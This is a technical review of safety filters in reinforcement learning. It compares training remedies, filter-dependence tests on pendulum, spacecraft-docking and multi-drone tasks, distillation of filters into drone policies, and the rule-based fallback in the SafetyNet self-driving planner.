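*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy to copy the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected. Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmark that recording executed actions lowered the reward, but this paper uses a different learning algorithm. Its critic evaluates only actions in the log, so it never needs to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal that the filter would have corrected.

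### Tests on four simulated tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the remedies on four tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor steady
- steering a point-like robot, the "seeker", around three obstacles to a goal
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C

Each version was trained seven times. The table gives average returns for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result for the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

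| Task | Environment side | Environment side, penalty | Policy side | Policy side, per-step loss | Policy side, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, policy-side training did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, as the theory predicted. Several of its runs never converged. Both policy-side remedies helped on all four tasks, and on each task at least one matched or beat environment-side training with a penalty. However, policy-side training took 3 to 12 times as long.

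Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the scores makes the remedies look better than they are. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 on the seeker task. The per-step results for building energy warrant particular caution because the paper gives exactly the same figures for A2C, which suggests a copying error.

The penalty's effect depended heavily on the task. On the quadrotor, a penalty weight of 2 cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and improved the return. On the pendulum, the environment-side policy almost never triggered the override after training, so the penalty had few interventions to remove, yet the same weight lowered the policy's return from −11.5 to −45.5.

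The problem can be severe for a policy that explores at random. On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy had an average return of −177.1, with 170 interventions. The per-step loss raised the return to about −7. On the seeker task, however, a penalty of weight 1 lowered A2C's return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised its interventions from 57 to 100. Part of the explanation may be that the squared distance penalizes the size of corrections more than their number, so a hundred corrections of 0.1 incur the same total penalty as a single correction of 1. An obstacle also always stands between the seeker and its goal, so the best safe route passes close to danger.

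### Correction penalties on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested a wider range of weights on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following it exactly would have taken the drone out of bounds. Their filter plans a short distance ahead and makes the smallest correction that leaves a safe path open.

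The experiment changed ordinary PPO training in three ways. The filter corrected actions during training, each correction incurred a squared-distance penalty, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. Using all three changes with a penalty weight of 1 gave the best return. The table compares different weights, with the filter on during every test. The maximum return is 250, and a lower rate of change means smoother commands.

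| Training | Return | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, 0.1 off the reward per violation | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 |

A moderate weight gave the highest return, while heavier weights made flight smoother but tracking worse. The jerkiness comes from chattering, in which the policy repeatedly steers toward a limit and the filter corrects it. The return was only slightly higher than that of ordinary training with a simple violation penalty (214.1 against 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14). But the filtered version at a weight of 1 broke the limits in only 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training without a penalty. Each filtered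 training step took about five times as long.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each of several policies. The filtered policy with a weight of 1 averaged 316.1 out of 375. Policies from ordinary training averaged 263.5 without a violation penalty and 311.7 with one, and the policy with the penalty flew more smoothly than the filtered one. All these scores measure the policy and filter together. In simulation, returns at low weights collapsed when the filter was turned off.

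### Blending the policy with its fallback

A fallback switch causes more aliasing than projection does, because its substitute action ignores the proposal. It therefore removes even the part of the gradient along the limit, which projection keeps. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switch with a gradual blend.

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action

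The weight λ is 0 when the system is far from danger and rises to 1 at the safety boundary. If the fallback push for the cart is 0 and λ is 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 1 execute as 0.3 and 0.5. They remain distinguishable, and half of the slope survives. How early the blend begins depends on a sharpness p, which training adjusts along with the policy:

λ = (e^(p × (1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the remaining safety margin, which falls from 1 to 0. With half the margin left, λ is 0.38 at a sharpness of 1 and 0.08 at a sharpness of 5. At the boundary, the fallback takes over completely and the aliasing returns.

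Cao and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole with a fallback that steered the cart to position 0, while the task rewarded positions of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. At 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the policy trained with a hard switch stopped reducing its interventions after about 20,000 steps, and its critic's error rose sharply. The blended policy kept reducing its use of the fallback.

On a simulated quadrotor, blending achieved a return of 740.8 with no safety violations, compared with 17.5 and an average of 50 violations for the hard switch. A projection filter achieved 132.4 but allowed an average of 877 violations, so its result is little evidence of how a projection that enforces its limits correctly would compare. Blending had no advantage in simulated insulin dosing, where both it and the switch avoided all violations and the switch had a slightly better return.

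### Why filtering need not lower the final return

Despite these difficulties, a safety filter need not reduce performance, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They compare a policy trained and used with a filter against the best policy that never breaks the safety rules.

The theorem requires a perfect filter, which has two properties. Whatever the policy proposes, the executed action must keep the system in a state from which it can stay safe forever. And if the proposed action already does so, the filter must leave it unchanged. Training must also start from such a state, rewards must be bounded, and neither the filter nor the rules of the environment may change over time. Under these conditions, for each state:

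highest value over all proposals, after filtering = highest value over all safe actions

For the cart, the left side covers proposals of any size and the right side covers pushes from 0 to 1. Both reach their maximum return of 1 at 0.5. Because the equality holds in every state, the best long-run return is also the same. If a policy's return is within a small amount of the best in the filtered environment, it is within the same amount of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter is active when the policy is used.

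Both properties matter. If an overcautious filter capped the push at 0.3, the best return would fall to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Many projection filters are overcautious because engineers often replace a complicated safe set with a simpler convex set that fits inside it. The theorem then does not fully apply, and the loss depends on how many useful actions the simpler set leaves out.

The theorem concerns the best return that training could reach, not how easily training reaches it, so it is compatible with aliasing. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, but only if its usual conditions on exploration and learning rates still hold. Neural-network training often has no convergence guarantee even without the filter. A2C's poor result on the pendulum therefore does not contradict the theorem.

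The guarantee also applies only to the policy and filter together. If the cart's task called for a push of 1.5, a policy that always proposed 5 would be optimal, since the filter would reduce every proposal to 1. That policy could fail badly without the filter. A penalty for corrections would make it score lower than a policy that proposes exactly 1.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks, running each method five times with no correction penalty. In one task the car drives to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. Computing a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and these tasks have at least 40 sensor readings, so the filters relied on learned approximations.

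One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of its fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could come almost to a stop. It allowed no violations in any run. The other filter used a learned safety score and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Policies trained with either filter earned returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. This result supports the theorem's conclusion but does not test the theorem directly, because neither filter was known to be perfect.

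### Adding the filter after training

The proof works because a policy trained with the filter can learn to propose the best safe action itself, while a frozen policy can't adapt to the filter's substitutions. Suppose each unit of power to the first motor earns 2 points and each unit to the second earns 1, and a policy trained without the shared limit proposes (8, 6), each motor's maximum. Projection gives (6, 4), worth 16 points, but (8, 2) also meets the limit and is worth 18. Further training with the filter on could find the better pair, since the part of the gradient left after projection, (½, −½), points towards it.

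Gros, Zanon and Bemporad pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) that projecting a policy trained without accounting for the projection does not generally give the best safe policy. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) addresses this weakness by changing how the filter measures distance, so that long-term performance also affects which safe action it substitutes.

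*Turning Safety into Competence*, the September 2026 paper on robot policies, measured what happens when the filter is added late. It also extended the optimality theorem to two-player contests, using the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. The result assumes that the opponent also plays safely and that whenever both players break a rule at once, exactly one of them is at fault.

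In the test, four-legged robots played a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, where a fall, a collision or a step out of bounds could lose the game at once. The policy trained with its filter won 76.5% of its simulated games, and the best of eight rivals won 56.0%. The pool of opponents included unfiltered and therefore reckless players. Against this policy, the strongest opponent in the pool won only 11 percentage points more often than it lost. The corresponding margins against the rivals were 54 to 75 points.

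Four of the rivals were trained without a filter and received the same filter only for the matches. In this game, the late filter raised their share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, it cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left that policy's share of violation-free games at about 69%. The researchers attribute the weak results to policies that kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering the filter.

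They also ran the attack-and-defence game on a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. The policy trained with the learned filter scored in 70% of its attacks and lasted until time ran out in 70% of its defences. The best unfiltered policy managed 50% and 60%, a difference of two trials in attack and one in defence. In the simulated touchdown game, the policy trained with the filter still broke a safety rule about one time in ten, and nobody has proved how far the equilibrium guarantee weakens when the filter makes mistakes.

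## Spacecraft and drones tested with the filter switched off

The touchdown scores measure a policy and its filter together. An on/off evaluation measures the policy separately by running the same frozen policy with and without the filter. The policy is safe by itself in the conditions tested if the results stay good without the filter, but depends on the filter if they get much worse.

An early test of this kind used a simulated car on a curved road with stationary pedestrians in its way. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained three driving policies, then gave each one 200 test drives with a steering filter and 200 without.

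| Training | Drives that hit a pedestrian, filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0% | 8.5% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0% | 44% |

The filter masks the differences between the three policies, which are almost indistinguishable when it is on, even though one of them trained without pedestrians. When the filter was off, the policy that had trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often as the policy that had learned to avoid them on its own.

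The filter also sometimes steered the car into the curb while avoiding pedestrians. During training, the unfiltered policy's curb-hitting rate fell from 100% to 8%, but the filtered policy's fell only to 30%. The table excludes curb strikes because the filter's designers did not class them as unsafe. Ferlez and colleagues report that the effect continued in testing. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the filtered policy completed the track on every test drive with the filter on, because a curb strike ended the drive.

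Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so luck could account for part of the gap between 8.5% and 44%.

### 880 policies and a docking manoeuvre

To account for luck, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten policies for each of their 88 set-ups, 880 in total. Each of the ten used a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. The team used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions.

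One task was to balance a pendulum. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another, first in two dimensions and then in three. It started at rest 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving any faster counted as a crash. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened on approach:

speed limit = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance in metres

The speed limit is 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres, so a spacecraft can stay within it and still arrive too fast to dock.

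The four filters combined two ways of detecting danger with two ways of correcting it. An explicit filter checks the state against a formula for the safe set, while an implicit filter simulates the fallback controller to see whether it could still keep the system safe. Each filter made corrections with either a Simplex switch or an active set-invariance filter (ASIF), which makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe.

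There were five training configurations:

- no filter and no safety penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for each unsafe step
- a filter and no penalty
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter, with the executed action in the training record

After training, every policy made 100 test runs with the filter and 100 without. These are the results for PPO with the implicit Simplex filter. The return includes a deduction for every step above the speed limit.

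| Task | Intervention penalty in training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 987.8 | 987.6 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 987.6 | 987.8 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | −33.3 | −23.5 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

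The pendulum policies triggered no interventions in testing, so removing the filter changed nothing. In 2D docking without a penalty, the filter intervened on 137 of the 483 steps in an average run. With the filter off, the spacecraft broke the speed limit on 148 of 176 steps and docked a third of the time.

In 3D docking, the policies trained with a penalty triggered one intervention in 1,000 test runs and docked just as reliably without the filter. The policies trained without a penalty also show only a small gap in success, 0.50 against 0.44, but this is not a good sign because their success was low with or without the filter.

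### Why only some policies depended on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes learn to depend on a filter. The random seed is one reason the results vary. Within a single set-up, they report, some of the ten policies kept working without the filter and others did not, and different seeds would probably have given a different split.

The published averages do not show how many policies docked reliably. A success rate of 0.34 could come from three or four reliable policies and six or seven useless ones, or from ten policies that each dock a third of the time. The standard deviation of success across runs, 0.47, would be the same in both cases.

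The intervention penalty also matters, but policies trained with it still came to depend on some filters. All the policies in this table were trained on 2D docking with PPO and an intervention penalty.

| Filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps above the speed limit per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Implicit Simplex | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
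| Explicit ASIF | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 |

Policies trained under ASIF filters still docked in more than three-quarters of runs with the filters off, but they exceeded the speed limit for about 150 steps on the way, so success rates alone understate the problem. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that Simplex filters are better for training because they step in only at the last moment, which leaves the policy more room to explore. This does not explain why the implicit Simplex filter did poorly.

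The penalty for interventions may have been too small. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, so 200 interventions would deduct only 0.2, while docking earned 1 point. The configuration without a filter deducted at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, a hundred times as much. It produced the most consistently good policies in the study, and the larger penalty may be part of the reason. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work. They recommend a filter with an intervention penalty when training itself has to be safe.

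They also found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. For example, in the pendulum task, when the training record contained executed actions, the PPO policies' average return fell from 851 to 307 without the filter, and the pendulum left its permitted range after about 65 of 200 steps. The SAC policies did equally well with and without it. The docking comparison is not very informative, because SAC usually docked in fewer than 6% of runs even with a filter, so its success rate could barely fall. Its return could still fall, and for policies trained with the implicit Simplex filter and a penalty, it dropped from 0.4 to −47.4 in 2D when the filter was off. The designers of the docking tasks had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

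Hamilton and colleagues' 2D results suggest that even policies trained without a filter can depend on one, although the researchers say this can happen only in policies trained with a filter. PPO policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for speeding docked in 73% of runs when the implicit Simplex filter was added for the test, and in 27% without it. Policies trained under that filter, also without the penalty, did slightly better on their own, docking in 34% of runs. Policies trained without a filter but with the penalty docked in 91% of runs with the filter and 93% without.

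If a policy does worse with its filter switched off, it therefore needs the filter, but training with the filter may not have caused that need. Finding the cause requires a comparison policy trained without the filter. The driving experiment included one, and its results suggest that training with the filter did cause the need, though the experiment had only one training run for each condition.

### Removing the filter from training as well

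An on/off evaluation changes only the test, whereas an ablation, in which researchers remove a component and retrain, also changes the policy. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation on policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits reduce computation and communication. The filter predicts the next state and, if the system is about to tilt too far, hands control to a fallback that uses the shortest possible wait. During training, the policy also loses 100 points for each intervention.

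Removing the filter and the penalty together shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on CartPole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's measured sideways deviation tripled. Because a penalty affects only training, these figures compare separately trained policies. They don't show how the original policies would behave without their filter, or whether the filter or the penalty produced the benefit.

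In testing, the filter intervened on only 0.4%, 0.04% and 2% of steps, so much of the benefit probably came from training. A more realistic quadrotor model with 12 state variables gives stronger evidence of this. The policy trained with the filter had an intervention rate of 0% in testing, so switching the filter off would have changed nothing in those runs. A policy trained without the filter and penalty tilted about twice as much, with nearly the same average wait. However, this compared single training runs. The filter's fallback had also failed its stability check at the chosen update rate, so an intervention was not guaranteed to help.

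### Two reasons a drone team collides without its filter

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a November 2026 paper by Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, begins with a practical reason to remove the filter, which is that a team's filter has to consider every pair of drones at once. The number of pairs rises from 3 for three drones to 190 for twenty. For twenty drones, each correction takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control cycle, and requires collecting every drone's position and proposed action in one place. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone and, in its local version, uses only information about what lies within about 3 metres.

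In training, three simulated drones start on a circle in a 10 by 10 metre arena, each with a goal on the opposite side. Four round obstacles stand in between, and a filter corrects every action. The table shows how five kinds of policy performed after Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter. One test used sixteen drones and two obstacles, a setup none of the policies had trained on.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 drones | Goals reached, 3 drones | Episodes with a collision, 16 drones |
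|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Judged on goals alone, SAC has a perfect score.

The policy collides without the filter partly because SAC's critic overvalues unsafe proposals during training. The reward function deducts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another drone, but the filter prevents every collision, so the policy never loses those points. Because of action aliasing, the critic values a proposal to fly straight through a neighbour as highly as the corrected flight, and the policy learns to make such proposals.

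Implicit Q-learning avoids this by learning only from executed actions. It estimates each state's value from the logged actions and leans towards the better ones. Suppose two actions appear equally often in the log, worth 10 and 0. A plain average gives 5. Gadipudi and colleagues give errors on the high side a weight of 0.7 and errors on the low side 0.3, so the estimate v settles where the two balance:

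0.7 × (10 − v) = 0.3 × (v − 0), so v = 7

When the policy then copies the better of the executed actions, those that the filter corrected can count up to six times as much as the rest.

The other cause is missing data. Because the filter keeps drones apart, the training log contains no near-collisions. Without the filter, a small steering error can take a drone closer to its neighbour than it ever came in training, and it has no examples of how to get away. Changing the algorithm cannot supply those examples. Drones trained with implicit Q-learning alone still collided in 8% of episodes with three drones and in every episode with sixteen, where close encounters are much more common.

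The results do not fully separate the two causes. With three drones, SAC with distillation had no collisions, even though its critic still learned from filtered proposals. In that test, examples of what to do near a collision were enough to outweigh the critic's bad values. With sixteen drones, the version with implicit Q-learning collided about half as often as the SAC version.

### Copying the filter into the policy

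Distillation trains one system to reproduce the outputs of another. Here the policy learns to reproduce the filter's corrections, particularly in the situations that the filter kept out of the log. Each training update works as follows:

1. The program draws 4,096 logged transitions for implicit Q-learning.
2. It builds 256 further states. About 40% are invented near-collisions, with drones within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. Another 30% come from the log, and the rest are logged states with the drones' positions shifted at random.
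3. In each of these states, a simple hand-written controller proposes flying towards the goal, with some sideways movement so that drones do not block each other.
4. The training filter corrects that proposal. The corrected action becomes the label, the answer the policy should give.
5. The program adjusts the policy to reduce the squared difference between its own action and the label, while also fitting the good logged actions from step 1.

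No drone has to fly in the invented states, so this part of training cannot cause a collision. The filter uses information about the whole arena to produce a label, but the trained policy needs only local observations. An attention layer combines any number of neighbours into an input of fixed size, so a policy trained with three drones can work with sixteen.

The hand-written controller limits what distillation alone can achieve, because the policy copies a filtered version of that controller and gets no signal about how to reach goals more often. The reward supplies this signal through implicit Q-learning. In the sixteen-drone test, adding the reward raised the share of goals reached from 92.6% to 99.6%, but it also raised collisions from 2% to 7%.

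### From copying errors to collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the copying error is small, a drone can enter its safety margin only by a limited distance. The main proof covers drones that follow velocity commands immediately.

Let h be the distance between a drone and the edge of an obstacle's 7.5-centimetre safety margin. It is zero at the edge and negative inside, and a collision requires h to fall below −0.075 metres. The filter allows h to shrink by at most 3h per second. Without the filter, the policy may approach faster than that, by an excess speed e. With steps of 0.05 seconds:

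next h ≥ 0.85 × h − 0.05 × e

Errors do not grow without limit, because each step carries over only 85% of the previous intrusion. If e stays at 0.15 metres per second, the lower limit on h settles where 0.15 × h = −0.05 × 0.15, which gives h = −0.05. The drone can go up to 5 centimetres into the margin, leaving 2.5 centimetres. It cannot hit this obstacle as long as e stays below 0.225 metres per second.

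Distillation keeps e small. If the filter's label obeys the limit for an obstacle, e is at most the difference between the policy's velocity and the label. For example, a policy that misses the label by 0.1 metres per second approaches the obstacle at most 0.1 metres per second too fast.

Turning the average training error into a collision probability requires an assumption about coverage. In use, the policy must not visit any group of states more than C times as often as distillation samples that group. If distillation never samples some kind of crowded crossing, for example, the drones must never encounter one. Under this assumption, for each obstacle and each step:

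probability of collision ≤ C × average of e² / 0.225²

The average covers the states used for distillation. If the typical (root-mean-square) excess is 0.05 metres per second and C is 1, the bound is 0.0025 / 0.0506, or about 5% per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and the per-step bounds then add up to far more than 100%, which guarantees nothing for the whole episode. One set of policies with about this much excess collided in only 0.7% of test episodes. The steady-error result is much more informative than the probability bound.

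The coverage assumption also doesn't remove the need to test with the filter off. Gadipudi and colleagues estimated C by running the policies in simulation without a filter. C was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but reached 8 for pairs of drones. They checked the step-by-step inequalities on 75 trained policies and found no exceptions. Among the 21 policies with velocity control, those with lower distillation error generally had fewer collisions.

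A real drone has momentum, so it cannot change its velocity instantly. For drones controlled through acceleration, the proof has an extra error term that can use up most of the safety margin. The researchers therefore rely on tests for these drones. All the policies in the table above and all the real drones they flew use acceleration control.

### Where the distilled policies still collide

The distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with local sensing and one or three drones. For comparison, Gadipudi and colleagues trained policies with their own implementation of Yang and colleagues' training-only filter. These policies collided in at most 4% of episodes with one drone, but with three drones and four obstacles they collided in up to 67% and reached few goals.

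The policies reached only 0 to 13% of their goals even with the filter on, so removing it did not cause the low goal rate. The safety term in their reward penalises approaching any obstacle or drone too fast, and every route through a crowded crossing involves approaching one.

Distilled policies that observed the whole arena collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three drones and four obstacles. Every collision was with an obstacle. These policies cut through narrow gaps where the local versions waited. With eight obstacles, one such policy collided in 98% of episodes, although this figure comes from a single training run.

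Local policies trained with three drones had no collisions in teams of up to eight with two obstacles, but larger teams did collide. With random starts and goals, collisions reached 3.3% of episodes at twenty drones. On the harder circular layout, the result for sixteen drones depended heavily on the weight given to distillation in training. Collisions occurred in 36% of episodes with a weight of 10, 7% with the standard weight of 50, and 1.3% with a weight of 100. None of these three policies had collisions on the training task, so testing only on that task would not have revealed the difference in safety.

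The team also flew real Crazyflie quadrotors in groups of three or five without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones met in a tight opening between obstacles and touched. The drones had followed their commands accurately, and the policy had steered them into each other.

### When the filter will always be there

Some designers never intend to remove the filter. *FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with many state variables, leaves safety out of the policy's reward and deploys the policy and filter together, so that the policy does not have to trade reward against safety. The football-playing robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* also keep their training filter. A poor score without the filter would not show that either design had failed at its task.

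The off test still measures how much protection remains if the filter stops working. Suppose a software fault disables a filter in one episode in 1,000, regardless of what the policy is doing. A policy that collides in 98% of unfiltered episodes would then add about one collision per 1,000 episodes, while one that collides in 8% would add one per 12,500. The real difference may be smaller, because a broken sensor can give the policy and the filter bad data at once. A filter may also fail partially, for instance by getting a distance wrong, and neither an on test nor an off test reproduces that.

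Switching off the filter on a real spacecraft would usually be too dangerous, so engineers have to test without it in simulation. In flight, they can log the policy's proposed actions and count the filter's interventions. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if every proposed action along a velocity-controlled drone's path meets the filter's limits, the drone would follow the same path without the filter. After the first intervention, the log is much weaker evidence of how the unfiltered drone would fly, because it would have taken a different path.

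A strict filter can intervene far more often than a policy breaks the speed limit without it. In 2D docking, PPO policies trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty broke the limit on about one step per run when tested with the filter off. When Hamilton and colleagues switched on the explicit ASIF filter, it intervened on 135 steps per run.

A policy needs to be tested again when its filter is replaced, even if both filters enforce the same rules. In 3D docking, policies trained with the speeding penalty and no filter docked in 80% of runs without a filter, but in only 3% under the implicit ASIF filter, which intervened on every step. Three groups of policies trained in different ways had exactly the same average return under that filter, so it evidently had full control of the spacecraft. Under the explicit ASIF filter, policies trained with the same penalty docked in 88% of runs.

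## SafetyNet: a learned driver with a rule-based fallback

In 2021 a self-driving car drove around downtown San Francisco using a neural network to plan its path and hand-written rules to check every plan. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues built the system at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, and describe it in *SafetyNet* (2021). Unlike the spacecraft and drone policies, SafetyNet's policy learned by imitating human drivers, and the rules played no part in its training. The rules therefore cannot have caused the policy's bad habits, though they can still hide them.

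### The planner and its checks

The learned policy is a planner, the part of a self-driving system that determines where the car goes next. Its inputs are a detailed map, the route, the traffic lights, and the positions of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It outputs a trajectory, which gives the car's position, heading and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. The network predicts how sharply the path should curve and how quickly the acceleration should change, and a simple vehicle model turns those numbers into positions. This rules out impossible movements, such as sliding sideways.

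The team trained the planner on up to 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, reducing the distance between the planner's positions and the human driver's. Recordings of good driving contain few mistakes to recover from, just as the drones' filtered logs contained no near-collisions. The team therefore moved the car out of position in some training examples, so the planner also learned to recover.

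Before the car follows a trajectory, the fallback layer checks three things:

- feasibility: acceleration, curvature and steering stay within limits taken from road tests
- legality: the car does not run a stop sign or red light, take another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface
- collision risk: the car does not overlap with the predicted position of any other road user, and keeps enough distance from the vehicle ahead

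If the trajectory passes every check, the car follows it unchanged. Otherwise the layer generates a set of candidates that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead and some make an emergency stop. The layer discards the candidates that fail the same checks and picks the one closest to the planner's proposal:

executed trajectory = the safe candidate τ that minimises ‖τ − proposed trajectory‖

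This resembles projection, except that it searches a short list of candidates instead of every safe trajectory. Suppose the planner proposes to pass a parked van 20 centimetres too close. The nearest safe trajectory would be the same manoeuvre a little further from the van. If the list contains no similar trajectory, the car may have to stop behind the van.

### Collisions down, passive driving up

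Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner trained on all 300 hours in simulation, with the fallback on and off. They used 80 further hours of recorded driving, cut into 25-second scenes. The simulated car drove itself through each scene, while other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid collisions.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback | Change |
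|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

A "collision" here means coming within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so some collisions would not have been crashes. A close call means passing within 25 centimetres of another road user, being less than 1.5 seconds from hitting one, or following less than a second behind one. Driving counts as passive when the car is at least 5 metres per second slower than the human driver was and is behind the human's position.

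The planner alone collided about once every 11 miles, and the complete system about once every 217. The fallback layer added 63 passive events per 1,000 miles, which Vitelli and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off. But most of the passive driving came from the planner. None of the checks requires the car to make progress, so the fallback layer cannot correct a planner that is too passive.

The system drove more than 150 miles on public roads with safety drivers on board, and the fallback had control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues say this confirms that the planner drives safely more than 90% of the time but needs a second layer for the rest. The road test was too short to confirm the simulated collision rate. At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a 150-mile drive would average 0.7 collisions, and about half of such drives would have none.

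### Five hours of training or three hundred

The strongest evidence of masking comes from a comparison of planners trained on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving. Without the fallback, the planners differed greatly. Those trained on less than 50 hours of data were unstable, and they collided far more often, left their routes, and in some cases never moved. The average error in the predicted position four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of data to 1.18 metres with 300.

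Vitelli and colleagues found that with the fallback on, safety events stayed close to zero no matter how much data the planner had trained on. They conclude that developers can safely deploy even immature planners and start learning from real roads early, which speeds up development. More data reduced the planner's collisions only slowly, so waiting for the planner to become safe by itself might have taken a long time.

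The same result also means the combined score had stopped measuring the planner. A developer who saw only that score would have had no reason to collect the other 295 hours of data. "Close to zero" is also relative, since even with the 300-hour planner the complete system had 45 close calls per 1,000 miles. Some of the safety could also be worthless, because a planner that never moves the car passes every check by proposing trajectories that are feasible, legal and free of collisions.

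Testing the fallback without a learned planner would have been a useful control. The fallback can hold a speed, follow another car and stop, so it is already a simple driver. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner at driving in simulation. If SafetyNet's fallback scored about as well by itself as it did with the 5-hour planner, the low collision rate would be evidence about the rules and almost no evidence about the network.

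Niendorf and Agon (2021) explain in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that Woven Planet's simulator could run the planner by itself, with the rules, or with the rest of the car's software, and that the team regularly tested it both alone and integrated. The team therefore did not rely on the combined score. The masking in the 5-to-300-hour comparison is visible only because the team published both sets of results.

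A more recent system shows a similar pattern. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) places a learned planner and a rule-based one behind a shared collision check. If neither planner proposes an acceptable trajectory, the car makes an emergency stop. Over 1,118 simulated scenarios, the car with both planners caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. With the check on, the learned planner alone caused 15 and the rule-based planner alone caused 17. Le Large and colleagues call the similar collision level across these three setups a verification floor.

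The check only partly explains the floor in collision counts. The team inspected the 16 collisions that remained with both planners and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five scenarios, for example, the car started in a collision or immediately before one. Good planners would have similar collision counts on such a benchmark even without an override.

### What the intervention log adds

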